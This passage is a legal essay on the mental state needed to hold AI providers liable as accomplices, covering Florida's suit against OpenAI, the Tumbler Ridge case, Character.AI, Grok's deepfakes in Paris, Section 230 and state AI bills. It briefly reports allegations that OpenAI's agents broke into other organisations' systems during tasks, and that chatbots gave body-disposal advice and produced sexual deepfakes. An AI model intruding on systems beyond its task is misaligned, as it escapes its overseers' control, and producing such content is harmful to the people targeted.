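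Sheppard, the defence lawyer who compared OpenAI's developers to the answering service in *Lauria*, considers whether American felony murder rules could get around the missing intent. Under these rules, someone who takes part in a serious crime such as robbery can be guilty of a killing during it if he showed reckless indifference to human life. She points out that a chatbot's indifference would not be enough, because the rule still requires a guilty mind for the original crime. She suggests changing the law so that prosecutors can rely on the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot has all the information that would make a person guilty.

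Her proposal would close the gap in Florida's theory, but she does not say whom the state would punish. If it punished the company, the company could be convicted of murder even if nobody there had heard of the murderer. That would be strict liability for the model's behaviour, even if the statute called it something else.

### Florida's civil suit and proposed crime

Florida avoids most of these problems in its civil suit, filed on June 1 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT has "aided and abetted" killings, but none of the suit's ten counts is for aiding and abetting. All ten concern OpenAI's own conduct in designing, testing and advertising the product.

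The state's civil claims also require less than an accomplice charge would. Four counts are for unfair or deceptive trade practices, for which the state can seek up to $10,000 per willful violation. The Florida statute defines "willful" to include cases where a company "should have known" its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state need not prove purpose. The negligence count requires only a lack of reasonable care, while the gross negligence count alleges conscious disregard for people's safety. Two product liability counts require no guilty mind. The remaining counts are for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

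Florida can support these claims with general knowledge. It alleges that Altman rushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review, despite warnings from the company's own scientists. It also cites his 2015 blog post about superhuman machine intelligence wiping out humanity. The warnings are decent evidence that OpenAI knew its product carried risks, and the blog post is much weaker evidence. Neither is evidence that anyone knew about a gunman in Tallahassee.

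Florida also alleges that a man used ChatGPT to plot the 2026 killings of two University of South Florida graduate students, and that ChatGPT advised him on how to dispose of bodies. Such advice could count as help with a murder if the killer got it beforehand, since it might make him more confident of getting away with the crime. If he got it only afterwards, it would point to the different offence of helping a killer escape detection.

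OpenAI moved the case to federal court because Florida had cited a federal law on children's privacy, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026). In September a judge sent the case back to state court for lack of federal jurisdiction, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). The ruling was about which court should hear the case, so it doesn't help either side on knowledge or intent.

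On September 28 Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state's lawyers pointed out that OpenAI's leaders had called for limits on AI development, and wrote that the leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI replied that it was committed to working with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

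Much of the evidence in that motion concerns OpenAI's agents, which had allegedly broken into other organisations' systems while carrying out their own tasks. No customer could be the principal in those incidents. They may show that OpenAI has trouble controlling its models, but they are not evidence that it knowingly helped anyone commit a crime.

In early September, Uthmeier also proposed a new criminal law that would make a company liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that "participates in a crime" (Reynolds, 2026, *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*). The law would target companies with "practical control" over a model's design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties would include large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. Lawmakers can't consider it before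 March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session.

As Uthmeier described it, the proposal identifies who would be liable but doesn't require them to have known or intended anything. Taken literally, it would make the provider in Case A a criminal each time its model helped with a fraud, however good its fraud team was. Legislators often add a mental element while drafting, and judges tend to read one into serious offences that lack it. If neither happened, Florida would go from something close to a purpose test to no test of mental state. The existing criminal investigation was still open when he made the proposal, but he can't use a new offence to punish OpenAI for a shooting in 2025.

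### Tumbler Ridge

Unlike Florida's case, the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits involve a user who had come to OpenAI's attention before the shooting. In June 2025, eight months earlier, OpenAI's systems flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account and the company banned it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the messages didn't show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, its threshold at the time for reporting a user to the police.

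That is good evidence that people at OpenAI knew about a particular user and worried about her, but weaker evidence that they knew of a plan to attack the school. Violent scenarios might be a plan, a fantasy or a story, and the employees apparently disagreed about which. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI did know of a plan, and that its global affairs team overruled staff who wanted to call the police. OpenAI denies overruling them. The employees' messages from that week could be the most important evidence in the case, because they should show how sure the employees were.

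The ban makes an accomplice charge harder to support because it ended OpenAI's help through the account its staff knew about. The suspect then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only later. If ChatGPT helped her through that account, nobody at the company knew at the time that she was back. To bring the case close to Case C, the victims would need evidence that somebody at OpenAI had recognised her and left the new account open, or had deliberately avoided checking. A weak system for catching banned users who return would at most support a claim of negligence.

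Canadian criminal law would be stricter than Florida's if such evidence turned up. Section 21 of the Criminal Code covers anyone who does something "for the purpose of aiding" a crime. Although this wording resembles Learned Hand's test, the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R v Hibbert* (1995) that "purpose" there means intention and doesn't require a desire for the crime to succeed. An employee who knowingly kept helping a future killer couldn't avoid liability by saying he had hoped she would change her mind. To convict the company, prosecutors would generally also have to show that a senior officer was at fault.

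The civil claims mainly allege a failure to warn, so they depend more on showing a legal duty than on proving assistance. The best-known California precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman and later killed her. The state's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The legislature later narrowed the rule to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

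OpenAI can argue that it isn't a therapist and that its user hadn't named a victim. The plaintiffs can answer that the company had a team reading conversations for signs of violence and a procedure for calling the police. Both are fair points. If judges extend the duty to chatbot companies, they will have to decide whether it starts when employees recognise a danger or when they should have recognised it. The second standard would also cover flags that no employee had read.

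OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting to the police, and no longer requires a named target or time. The new threshold would have made a report more likely in June 2025. The change doesn't prove that the old threshold was unreasonable, and American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove earlier negligence.

### Google and Character.AI

A federal court in Florida has let a claim of aiding and abetting go forward against Google over chatbots run by another company, Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued both companies after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. Character.AI, which was founded by former Google engineers, offers chatbots that play fictional characters. Garcia alleged that Google knew from its own earlier research that such chatbots could be dangerous and then supplied the start-up with computing power.

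In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that these allegations were enough for a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongs. Florida's civil test, like section 876 of the Restatement, requires knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. The claim could proceed even though nobody at Google had heard of the boy, because the wrong Google allegedly assisted was distributing a defective product.

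This route is easier for plaintiffs than the one in Case C, because a supplier may know that its business customer's product is unsafe without knowing what a particular user is doing. If a model maker knows that a bank's chatbot regularly gives fraudsters access to other people's accounts, it could face a similar claim without knowing any fraudster's name. But Conway decided only whether the case could continue, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so nobody had to prove what Google knew. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*, two months later, also gave suppliers better arguments than Google had.

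### Grok in Paris

French prosecutors are explicitly using the word "complicity". Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made Grok and owned X.

The Paris prosecutor's office began investigating X in January 2025, at first over its algorithms. On 3 February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices. The suspected offences included complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children, as well as sexual deepfakes and denial of crimes against humanity. The denial allegation arose from a post in which Grok claimed, in French, that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. Prosecutors also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino,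 to voluntary interviews in April. Musk called the search a political attack, and X denied wrongdoing.

Article 121-7 of the French Criminal Code makes an accomplice of anyone who "knowingly" aids or assists a crime. French judges don't require an accomplice to share the principal's aims, as the Lafarge ruling of 2021 showed. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove that somebody at X knew Grok was producing the images and let it continue, but not that anyone there wanted the images to exist. In France, a company is liable only for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf, so a junior moderator's knowledge probably wouldn't be enough.

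The evidence of knowledge may be much better than in the Florida case. Ikner's conversations were private, while Grok's images appeared on a public website that its owner uses constantly. Newspapers and governments complained about them within days. In the second week of January, X restricted image generation on its site to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. It would be hard to show that an executive knew about images Grok produced before the first complaints. The case would be stronger for images it produced between the complaints and an effective block, since X could have switched the feature off.

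The restriction to subscribers could help either side. X could argue that requiring payment details made abusers easier to identify. A prosecutor could compare the restriction to the inflated rent in *Lauria*, since for a few days X charged for access to a tool it knew people were misusing. But most subscribers weren't paying for abusive images, so this is fairly weak evidence that X had a stake in the crime.

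Complicity fits some of these suspected offences better than others. Someone who asks for a sexual image of a child and keeps it is a principal, and the company may be an accessory. The post about Auschwitz was Grok's own text. Unless a user deliberately prompted it, there is no obvious principal whom the company could have helped, and prosecutors would have to treat somebody at the company as responsible for publishing it.

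### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

In the United States, a provider may try to end a case under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act before the court considers what the provider knew or intended. Section 230, the 1996 law that reversed the Prodigy decision, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. It therefore protects a website from liability for a defamatory comment written by a user, but not for the website's own articles.

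A chatbot's answer looks more like the article, because the user supplies only a question and the company's model composes new sentences in reply. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting or analysing other people's content, and so isn't protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Neither his remark nor their later opinion binds a court, but both are consistent with the statute's words "in whole or in part".

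The best argument for protecting AI companies from liability is that a model responds to users' requests by recombining what other people wrote. Courts have protected search engines that display short extracts from websites, and a chatbot that quotes a web page does something similar. In the Ninth Circuit, a service loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A chatbot might therefore still be protected if it corrects the spelling in a fraudster's email, but probably not if it invents the email's story about a fake bank.

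OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT gave Ikner only publicly available facts would also help it argue for immunity, because its case would be stronger if it had only passed on other people's information. But that argument weakens the more ChatGPT selected and combined those facts for one user's purposes.

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so it couldn't stop a federal prosecution for aiding a murder or a fraud. It does override inconsistent state law, so OpenAI could raise it against Florida. But in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a modelling website for failing to warn her about two men who were using it to find rape victims. Her claim concerned what the company itself allegedly knew, and didn't depend on treating it as the publisher of anyone's posts. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who sued in California, can make much the same argument about OpenAI's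 silence.

Even if a provider loses on Section 230, the victims still have to prove the mental state that their claim requires. Character.AI relied mainly on the constitutional right to free speech when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit, while Google's part of the case depended on its knowledge and assistance.

### Writing a mental state into AI law

Legislators can choose a mental state directly, and in 2025 and 2026 they made very different choices. These are the operative words of four laws and bills:

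| Measure | Words on the mental state | Lowest state of mind that counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (in force since January 2026) | "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" | Purpose |
| Illinois Senate Bill 3444 (introduced in 2026) | "did not intentionally or recklessly cause the critical harms" | Recklessness |
| GUARD Act (introduced in the US Senate in 2025) | "knowing or with reckless disregard" | Recklessness |
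| California Assembly Bill 621 (signed in 2025) | "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" | Recklessness |

The Texas law forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent of making people harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The law also protects a company when someone else uses its system for a forbidden purpose. The provider in Case E would face liability because it advertised to criminals, but the provider in Case C probably would not, even though it knew about the fraud.

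The Illinois bill would shield developers of frontier models, the most expensive and capable ones, from liability for "critical harms" if they had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms are disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

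Because of that threshold, the bill would not have affected the Florida State or Tumbler Ridge cases. Oddly, it would let people sue a careless developer over a shooting that killed two people but not over an attack that killed two hundred. Companies might correctly reply that only the largest claims could bankrupt them, but the disasters behind those claims are also the ones that most need preventing. The bill wouldn't protect a developer that knew its model was helping with such an attack and carried on, since knowledge also satisfies a recklessness test.

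The GUARD Act, sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create criminal fines, including for companies that make a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. The company would need to know only about the chatbot's tendencies, not about any particular child, so a test report that an executive had received could be enough. "Knowing" therefore requires much less here than in an ordinary charge of aiding a crime.

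Other American proposals use rules of product liability. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let people sue developers over unreasonable designs and missing warnings without having to prove that anyone knew of the victim. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers that publish technical details about their models from some suits over professionals' use of their tools, though not in cases of recklessness or wilful misconduct. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove whatever state of mind the claim requires.

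California's Bill 621 comes closest to addressing suppliers that know of a customer's wrongdoing but are indifferent to it. It covers both services that make pornographic deepfakes of real people and the companies that keep those services running. If such a company receives evidence that a customer is running an unlawful deepfake service and hasn't stopped supplying it after 30 days, the law presumes the guilty state of mind. Suppliers don't have to look for bad customers, but they can't ignore a well-supported complaint about one. A host in Cox's position, with good evidence against a customer but unwilling to lose the revenue, would have 30 days to stop supplying that customer before the presumption applied.

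## Which standard should apply to AI providers

Texas lawmakers chose purpose and Californian lawmakers chose recklessness. Both choices have respectable precedents, so which is better depends partly on what makes it wrong to help a wrongdoer, which philosophers have long argued about, and partly on how a rule would work for a company whose customers are nearly all innocent. The four serious candidates are purpose, knowledge of a particular customer's wrong, a test that varies with the harm, and a regulatory duty of care that doesn't depend on complicity.

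### The case for purpose

A purpose test gives companies fair warning. A provider's managers know what they are trying to achieve, even if they don't know what customers are doing, so they can tell in advance whether they are breaking the law. They can sell a general-purpose tool without vetting each buyer, and the test gives them little reason to read users' conversations.

Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, identifies three principles behind the requirement of intention. The first is equal guilt. The law convicts an accomplice of the principal's own crime, so the accomplice's fault should roughly match the principal's. Kadish imagines an employee, ill in bed, who gives a known burglar the combination to his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch him some papers. If the burglar later goes back for the cash, the employee has taken a disgraceful risk, but he isn't a burglar. The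 second is that people couldn't carry on ordinary business if they had to worry about every crime their customers might commit. The third is individualism, the belief that adults are responsible for what they freely do, and that another person becomes responsible for it only by intentionally helping them.

Kadish thinks the rule really rests on individualism, which he doesn't find rationally convincing. He imagines a man who drives over a mountain in winter on bald tyres, skids and kills someone. The death also required a rainstorm, a sudden freeze and a hitchhiker at the side of the road, but nobody blames the driver less for that. We react differently when the intervening event is another person's decision, although, as Kadish remarks, people "aren't all that unpredictable". For example, an AI provider whose investigator has watched an account send scam emails every day for a month can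 predict tomorrow's emails better than the driver could predict ice.

The main objection to a purpose test is that it excuses the seller who doesn't care. Girgis (2013), in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability*, gives the example of a getaway driver who takes his fee in advance and so doesn't care whether the burglary happens. Almost everyone would call him an accomplice, but the burglary's success is not his purpose. The provider in Case C is similar if the fraudster has already paid for a year's subscription.

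Defenders of the purpose test can reply that juries may infer purpose from a seller's behaviour, and that a lesser offence can cover sellers who merely know of a customer's wrongdoing. But if a jury may infer purpose from a company's indifference, the company loses the fair warning that made the test attractive. A lesser offence for people who knowingly help may be a good idea, but it is a knowledge test with a lighter sentence, so it doesn't support the purpose test.

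The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe looks for a standard between knowledge and purpose. As Girgis explains it, an intention normally disposes a rational person to take steps towards his goal and not to reopen the decision over facts he has already weighed. Yaffe would require an accomplice to intend to aid the crime, but would accept an intention that has only the second effect. The driver need not be ready to help the burglary along, as long as he has settled that the burglary is no reason to stay at home. In Case C, an executive who read the investigator's report, weighed the fraud against the revenue and treated the matter as settled might qualify.

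Girgis doubts that people can intend something they aren't at all disposed to bring about. He also points out that someone who merely knows about a crime can be just as unwilling to reconsider as someone who intends it. That seems right, and jurors would find the difference even harder to see than philosophers do.

Girgis would instead require the accomplice to intend that the principal form or keep his criminal plan, without intending or expecting the plan to fail. A getaway driver meets this test because his services are needed only if there is a burglary. A cashier who sells a hammer to a suspected housebreaker normally doesn't, since people buy hammers for many reasons. The provider in Case E needs customers with criminal plans, so it would be an accomplice. Selling an ordinary chatbot subscription is more like selling the hammer. But if an account is used only for fraud, the provider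 keeps the customer only while he keeps his plan, so Case C is hard to classify and falls between the cashier and the driver.

### Knowing and carrying on

A knowledge test avoids these puzzles about what the seller wanted. The provider in Case C knew it was helping to cheat people and kept doing so when it could have stopped. The victims seem to have little reason to care whether it also hoped the fraud would succeed.

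*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2013) defends the moral view behind this test, that a person who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit in it even if he shares none of the wrongdoer's aims, though sharing them makes him worse. One of the book's concerns is aid workers who have to supply a warlord to reach starving people. On this account, they are complicit even though they share none of the warlord's aims, although helping him may be the lesser evil. The provider in Case C is complicit for the same reason, and it has no humanitarian purpose that could justify its help.

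In their short summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin add that wilfully overlooking a wrong may not be complicity if it contributes nothing to it. A provider that closes a fraudster's account but doesn't call the police may therefore have behaved badly without being an accessory. That would change if criminals were bolder because they knew the company never reported anyone.

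Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, bases complicity on intentional participation. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his principle that people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make. Kutz's main example is a joint project, such as a picnic for which one person buys the wine and another the cheese. A chatbot company and a fraudster don't have a joint project in this sense, so the principle doesn't help much in judging Case C.

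It is more useful for judging people inside a company. Kutz describes an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. Kutz holds him complicit because he keeps working there, whatever doubts he may have about his employer's aims. An engineer who disapproves of the security agency in Case D but adapts the model anyway is in much the same position, if the company is doing wrong by supplying the agency.

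Pauer-Studer worries that people accused of complicity will describe their intentions in whatever way suits them, and that some will believe their own descriptions. She would therefore ask whether a person's account of his job is coherent, given what the institution does. "I only improve the search function" is a fair description of work on a visa system, but not if the search function picks prisoners for interrogation.

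The usual objection to a knowledge test is that it covers too many people. Girgis thinks it would be wrong to convict the cashier of breaking and entering, though he may deserve blame or punishment for something else. AI providers would add that a knowledge test penalizes companies that investigate, since only they learn about frauds, and that nervous companies will ban anyone who looks suspicious.

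Much of this can be answered. The test makes a provider liable only if it keeps serving a customer after learning of the wrongdoing, so a provider that closes the account promptly is safe. Lawmakers could add a deadline for acting on a discovery, like the 30 days in California's deepfake law, although 30 days is far too long for a fraud that empties bank accounts daily. A strict knowledge test should also cause less over-blocking than any test that requires less, because a typical flag falls well short of knowledge. Banned customers would still need a right of appeal.

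But no version of the test reaches a company that never looks, even one that treats wilful blindness as knowledge.

### A test that varies with the harm

Few people would judge a company that helped someone cheat on a free trial as harshly as one that helped someone plan a bombing, even if both were equally sure of what the customer was doing. Under a graded test, a court would accept a less culpable mental state when the harm is graver, the help is more closely tailored to the wrongdoer, and refusing would burden the provider less. Closing one suspicious account is a much smaller burden than cutting off a hospital because one of its thousands of users may be a criminal.

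Mentzer's sliding scale for terrorism cases is a simple version, in which stronger help makes up for weaker proof of the mental state. Lepora and Goodin offer a fuller one. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, writes it as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and what he knew about his contribution and its wrongness. Contribution depends on factors such as how central the help was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether he could have reversed it. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not responsible for it, so he bears no blame.

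Suppose we score badness from 0 to 10 and the other factors from 0 to 1. In Case C, the provider shares none of the fraudster's aims, but it is fully responsible (1) for helping with a fraud (4) to which the model contributed a fair amount (0.5). Its blame is 1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2. In Case D, the engineers only suspect what the agency will do (0.5), but the wrong is torture (9) and they built the tool for the agency (0.8). Their blame is 0.5 × 9 × 0.8 = 3.6, so they are more to blame than the provider in Case C, although they know less.

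Lowering one made-up score could reverse that ranking, though many people would agree with it. If the model contributed only 0.4 to the torture, the result for Case D would be 1.8. The summary's version of the formula also oddly adds as much blame for sharing a shoplifter's purpose as for sharing a murderer's, because badness appears only in its first half.

A graded test matches our intuitions because it takes account of everything that affects them, but that also means nobody can tell in advance what a court will decide. Kadish partly answers this objection by pointing out that criminal law already contains many questions of degree, and he quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly". Drivers manage even though they have to guess what a jury will think reckless, but a provider makes such guesses about thousands of accounts a day.

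A better reply is to set the mental state required for each crime in advance. A statute could require specific knowledge for most crimes and accept recklessness for a short list of grave ones, such as mass killing. Kadish mentions limits of this sort, such as requiring that the help be substantial and covering only serious crimes. The German rule for everyday professional acts shows that judges can work with a few fixed levels instead of a sliding scale.

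If the law accepts a less culpable mental state, it should also make the offence less serious. Kadish compares two pistol coaches. One lets her students shoot close to a footpath, and a stray bullet kills a walker. The other picks a safer spot, but one of her students has threatened a man who often walks there. She ignores the risk that the student will shoot him, and the student does. Both coaches recklessly risked a death. Kadish argues that ignoring a risk of murder doesn't make the second coach guilty of murder, though she could be guilty of manslaughter. By the same reasoning, a provider whose staff ignored clear signs of a planned massacre could deserve a severe penalty, but for recklessness, not murder.

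### A duty of care

The last option is to keep complicity narrow and have a regulator enforce a separate duty. The regulator could require providers to review serious flags within a set time, close accounts they have confirmed as criminal, and hear appeals from people they have banned. A provider that broke these rules would answer for its own failure rather than for its customer's fraud, so nobody would have to prove that it knew about any particular fraud. This is roughly how the law treats a bank that misses a suspicious transfer.

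Unlike a knowledge test, a duty of care covers a provider that never checks what its customers are doing. The regulator can also weigh harms that a jury seldom sees, such as the way monitoring intrudes on innocent customers.

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, proposes a simpler standard, under which a provider should be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human adviser liable. He would similarly judge self-driving cars by whether a reasonable human driver would have avoided the accident. He also cites a case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund.

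His rule works well for bad medical or legal advice, where the law compares what the adviser said with what a competent professional would have said, but it works badly for complicity, which depends on what the adviser knew or wanted. A court could instead ask what a human would have realised from reading the same conversation. But the provider would then be liable on the basis of facts that nobody at the provider had noticed, which amounts to constructive knowledge. That might be acceptable in a claim for damages, but it would be a poor basis for a conviction.

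Critics of regulation worry that fines put a price on harm instead of condemning it. Some evidence comes from an experiment that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000, in which some day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents felt they were paying for the extra time. A provider that can predict its fines for customers' fraud might likewise treat them as a cost of doing business.

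The fine in Haifa was small, but a regulator can set larger ones or suspend a service. More importantly, lawmakers can use both regulation and complicity. A company fined for careless monitoring could then still be an accessory if it knew about a fraud and carried on, so paying the fine wouldn't entitle it to help fraudsters. But detailed duties are easier to meet for a company with a thousand reviewers than for one with five employees, so the duties should depend on a provider's size and on what its model can do.

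### If a rival would have served the customer

The provider in Case C might say that closing the account would have achieved nothing, because the fraudster would have quickly opened another with a competitor. Sometimes this is true. After Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit, the unit reportedly planned to use Amazon's cloud. By this argument, a company can't be to blame for not refusing if a refusal would change nothing.

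Gardner (2006), in *Complicity and causality*, argues that nobody can be implicated in a wrong without making a difference to it. That premise looks most helpful to the provider, but Gardner doesn't conclude from it that replaceable helpers are innocent. In his view, they make a difference by replacing a crime committed without their help with one committed with it.

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, thinks this stretches the idea of a cause. Someone who gives a murderer a red shirt instead of a green one also changes the crime, but doesn't contribute to the killing. Kutz drops the causal requirement and holds that help need only be of a kind that could have contributed. He discusses an 1894 Alabama case in which the brothers-in-law of a judge named Tally were hunting a man called Ross. Tally telegraphed the operator not to deliver a warning to Ross, and the brothers-in-law killed Ross.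 Nobody could show that the warning would have saved him, but the court held that it was enough to have deprived him of "a single chance of life".

Kutz applies the same reasoning to the government lawyers who wrote memos defending the abuse of detainees after the September 11, 2001 attacks. He blames the lawyers even though he thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened if they had refused.

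So the replaceable provider loses on either theory. Its position is also worse than Tally's, because its model wrote the emails. If being replaceable were a defense and a fraudster could choose among five providers, each could point to the other four, and none would be responsible for help that he had to get from one of them.

Being replaceable can still reduce a provider's blame. Kadish recounts that the *Model Penal Code*'s drafters worried about punishing help so minor that the criminal could easily have found it elsewhere. His examples include showing an arsonist how to fasten a seat belt. Such help is trivial mostly because it contributes so little, not because others could have given it. Writing a convincing scam in twelve languages is substantial help even if three companies could have done it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* describes contributions that are necessary on only some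 of the paths to a wrong, such as that of a back-up assassin who is needed only if the first one misses. A provider with many rivals is less central to the fraud than a sole supplier would be, which might justify a lighter sentence.

The fraudster also might not easily find another provider. Few companies sell the most capable models, a rival may ban him too, and each new account takes time to set up. If he would go straight to a competitor, the provider has a reason to warn that competitor.

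### The five cases compared

The table applies four mental-state standards to the five test cases. It assumes that the help was substantial and that proof of a more culpable state of mind also satisfies any less demanding standard.

| Case | Purpose | Specific knowledge | Wilful blindness | Constructive knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: Knows only that some customers commit fraud | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable only if a reasonable search would have found this fraud |
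| B: Nobody has read the flag | Not liable | Not liable | Liable only if someone strongly suspected this account and avoided the flag | Probably liable |
| C: Investigator has confirmed the fraud | Probably not liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| D: Adapts a model for an agency known for torture | Not liable without more evidence | Liable only if staff knew how the agency would use it | Liable if staff strongly suspected the use and avoided asking | Probably liable |
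| E: Advertises to criminals | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Case A is easy except under constructive knowledge, where the result depends on how hard the provider should have searched. A regulator is better placed than a court to set that standard, since it can publish the requirements before anyone breaks them.

In Case B, constructive knowledge depends on what a reviewer would have seen. If the conversation contained a list of victims, a reasonable provider would probably have found the fraud. If it contained two slightly odd emails, a reasonable reviewer might have cleared the account, and the unread flag would be very weak evidence of constructive knowledge.

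The purpose and knowledge tests differ most sharply in Case C, where the knowledge test gives the better answer. The usual worries about innocent business don't apply, because the provider has already identified the fraud and can stop helping without affecting anyone else. A purpose test would protect only the provider's wish to keep the money. The exception is an account that the police have asked the provider to keep open.

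In Case D the answers are mostly conditional because the agency's record doesn't show how it will use the model. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* judges a similar case more harshly. It says that consultants who customise a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are joint wrongdoers, which is worse than being accomplices. That seems right if the consultants know the plan and work to carry it out, but too harsh if they believe they are building a visa system.

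Wilful blindness is the most useful standard in Case D because the provider can ask the customer. If its engineers strongly suspect the answer and avoid asking, a court should treat them as knowing it. It would be much less fair to expect a company that sells a million identical subscriptions to ask every customer.

In Case E, the provider has invited criminals to use its model but may never learn what any of them did. It would then escape liability under a literal requirement of specific knowledge, even though its liability looks uncontroversial. A law based on knowledge should therefore expressly make purpose sufficient too, as Milanovic proposed for states that aid other states' wrongs.

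### Where criminal and civil law can differ

Hurd and Moore (2016), in *Untying the Gordian Knot of Mens Rea Requirements for Accomplices*, want American criminal law to match moral blameworthiness more closely. That is a sensible aim for criminal law, which punishes and condemns. But civil courts mostly decide who should bear a loss, and a company can fairly owe money without deserving to be called a criminal.

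To convict a provider of the customer's own offence, prosecutors should have to prove purpose, or near-certain knowledge of a serious crime. For other knowing help, a separate facilitation offence with a lower penalty is fairer, because it doesn't equate an indifferent seller with the fraudster. Several American states already have such offences. Kadish warns that America overuses criminal law, and would prefer narrow statutes to a general rule against reckless help. His caution is a good reason not to convict anyone for failing to read a flag about a customer.

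In civil cases, specific knowledge should be enough to make a provider liable, and wilful blindness should count as knowledge. Justice Sotomayor's opinion in *Cox* shows how a court can apply a knowledge test without making a company liable for every customer it has doubts about. If a provider confirmed that a customer was committing fraud and kept helping, a pensioner who lost her savings to that fraud has a much stronger claim to be repaid than the provider has to keep its money.

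Constructive knowledge should be the standard in regulation and in ordinary negligence claims, where the provider is held responsible for its own carelessness. Lepora and Goodin would go further as a matter of morality, since they also blame helpers who could and should have known. But a careless company is less culpable than one that knew, so it should pay less. A court could order it to pay a share of the victim's loss instead of holding it liable for the full amount as the fraudster's partner.
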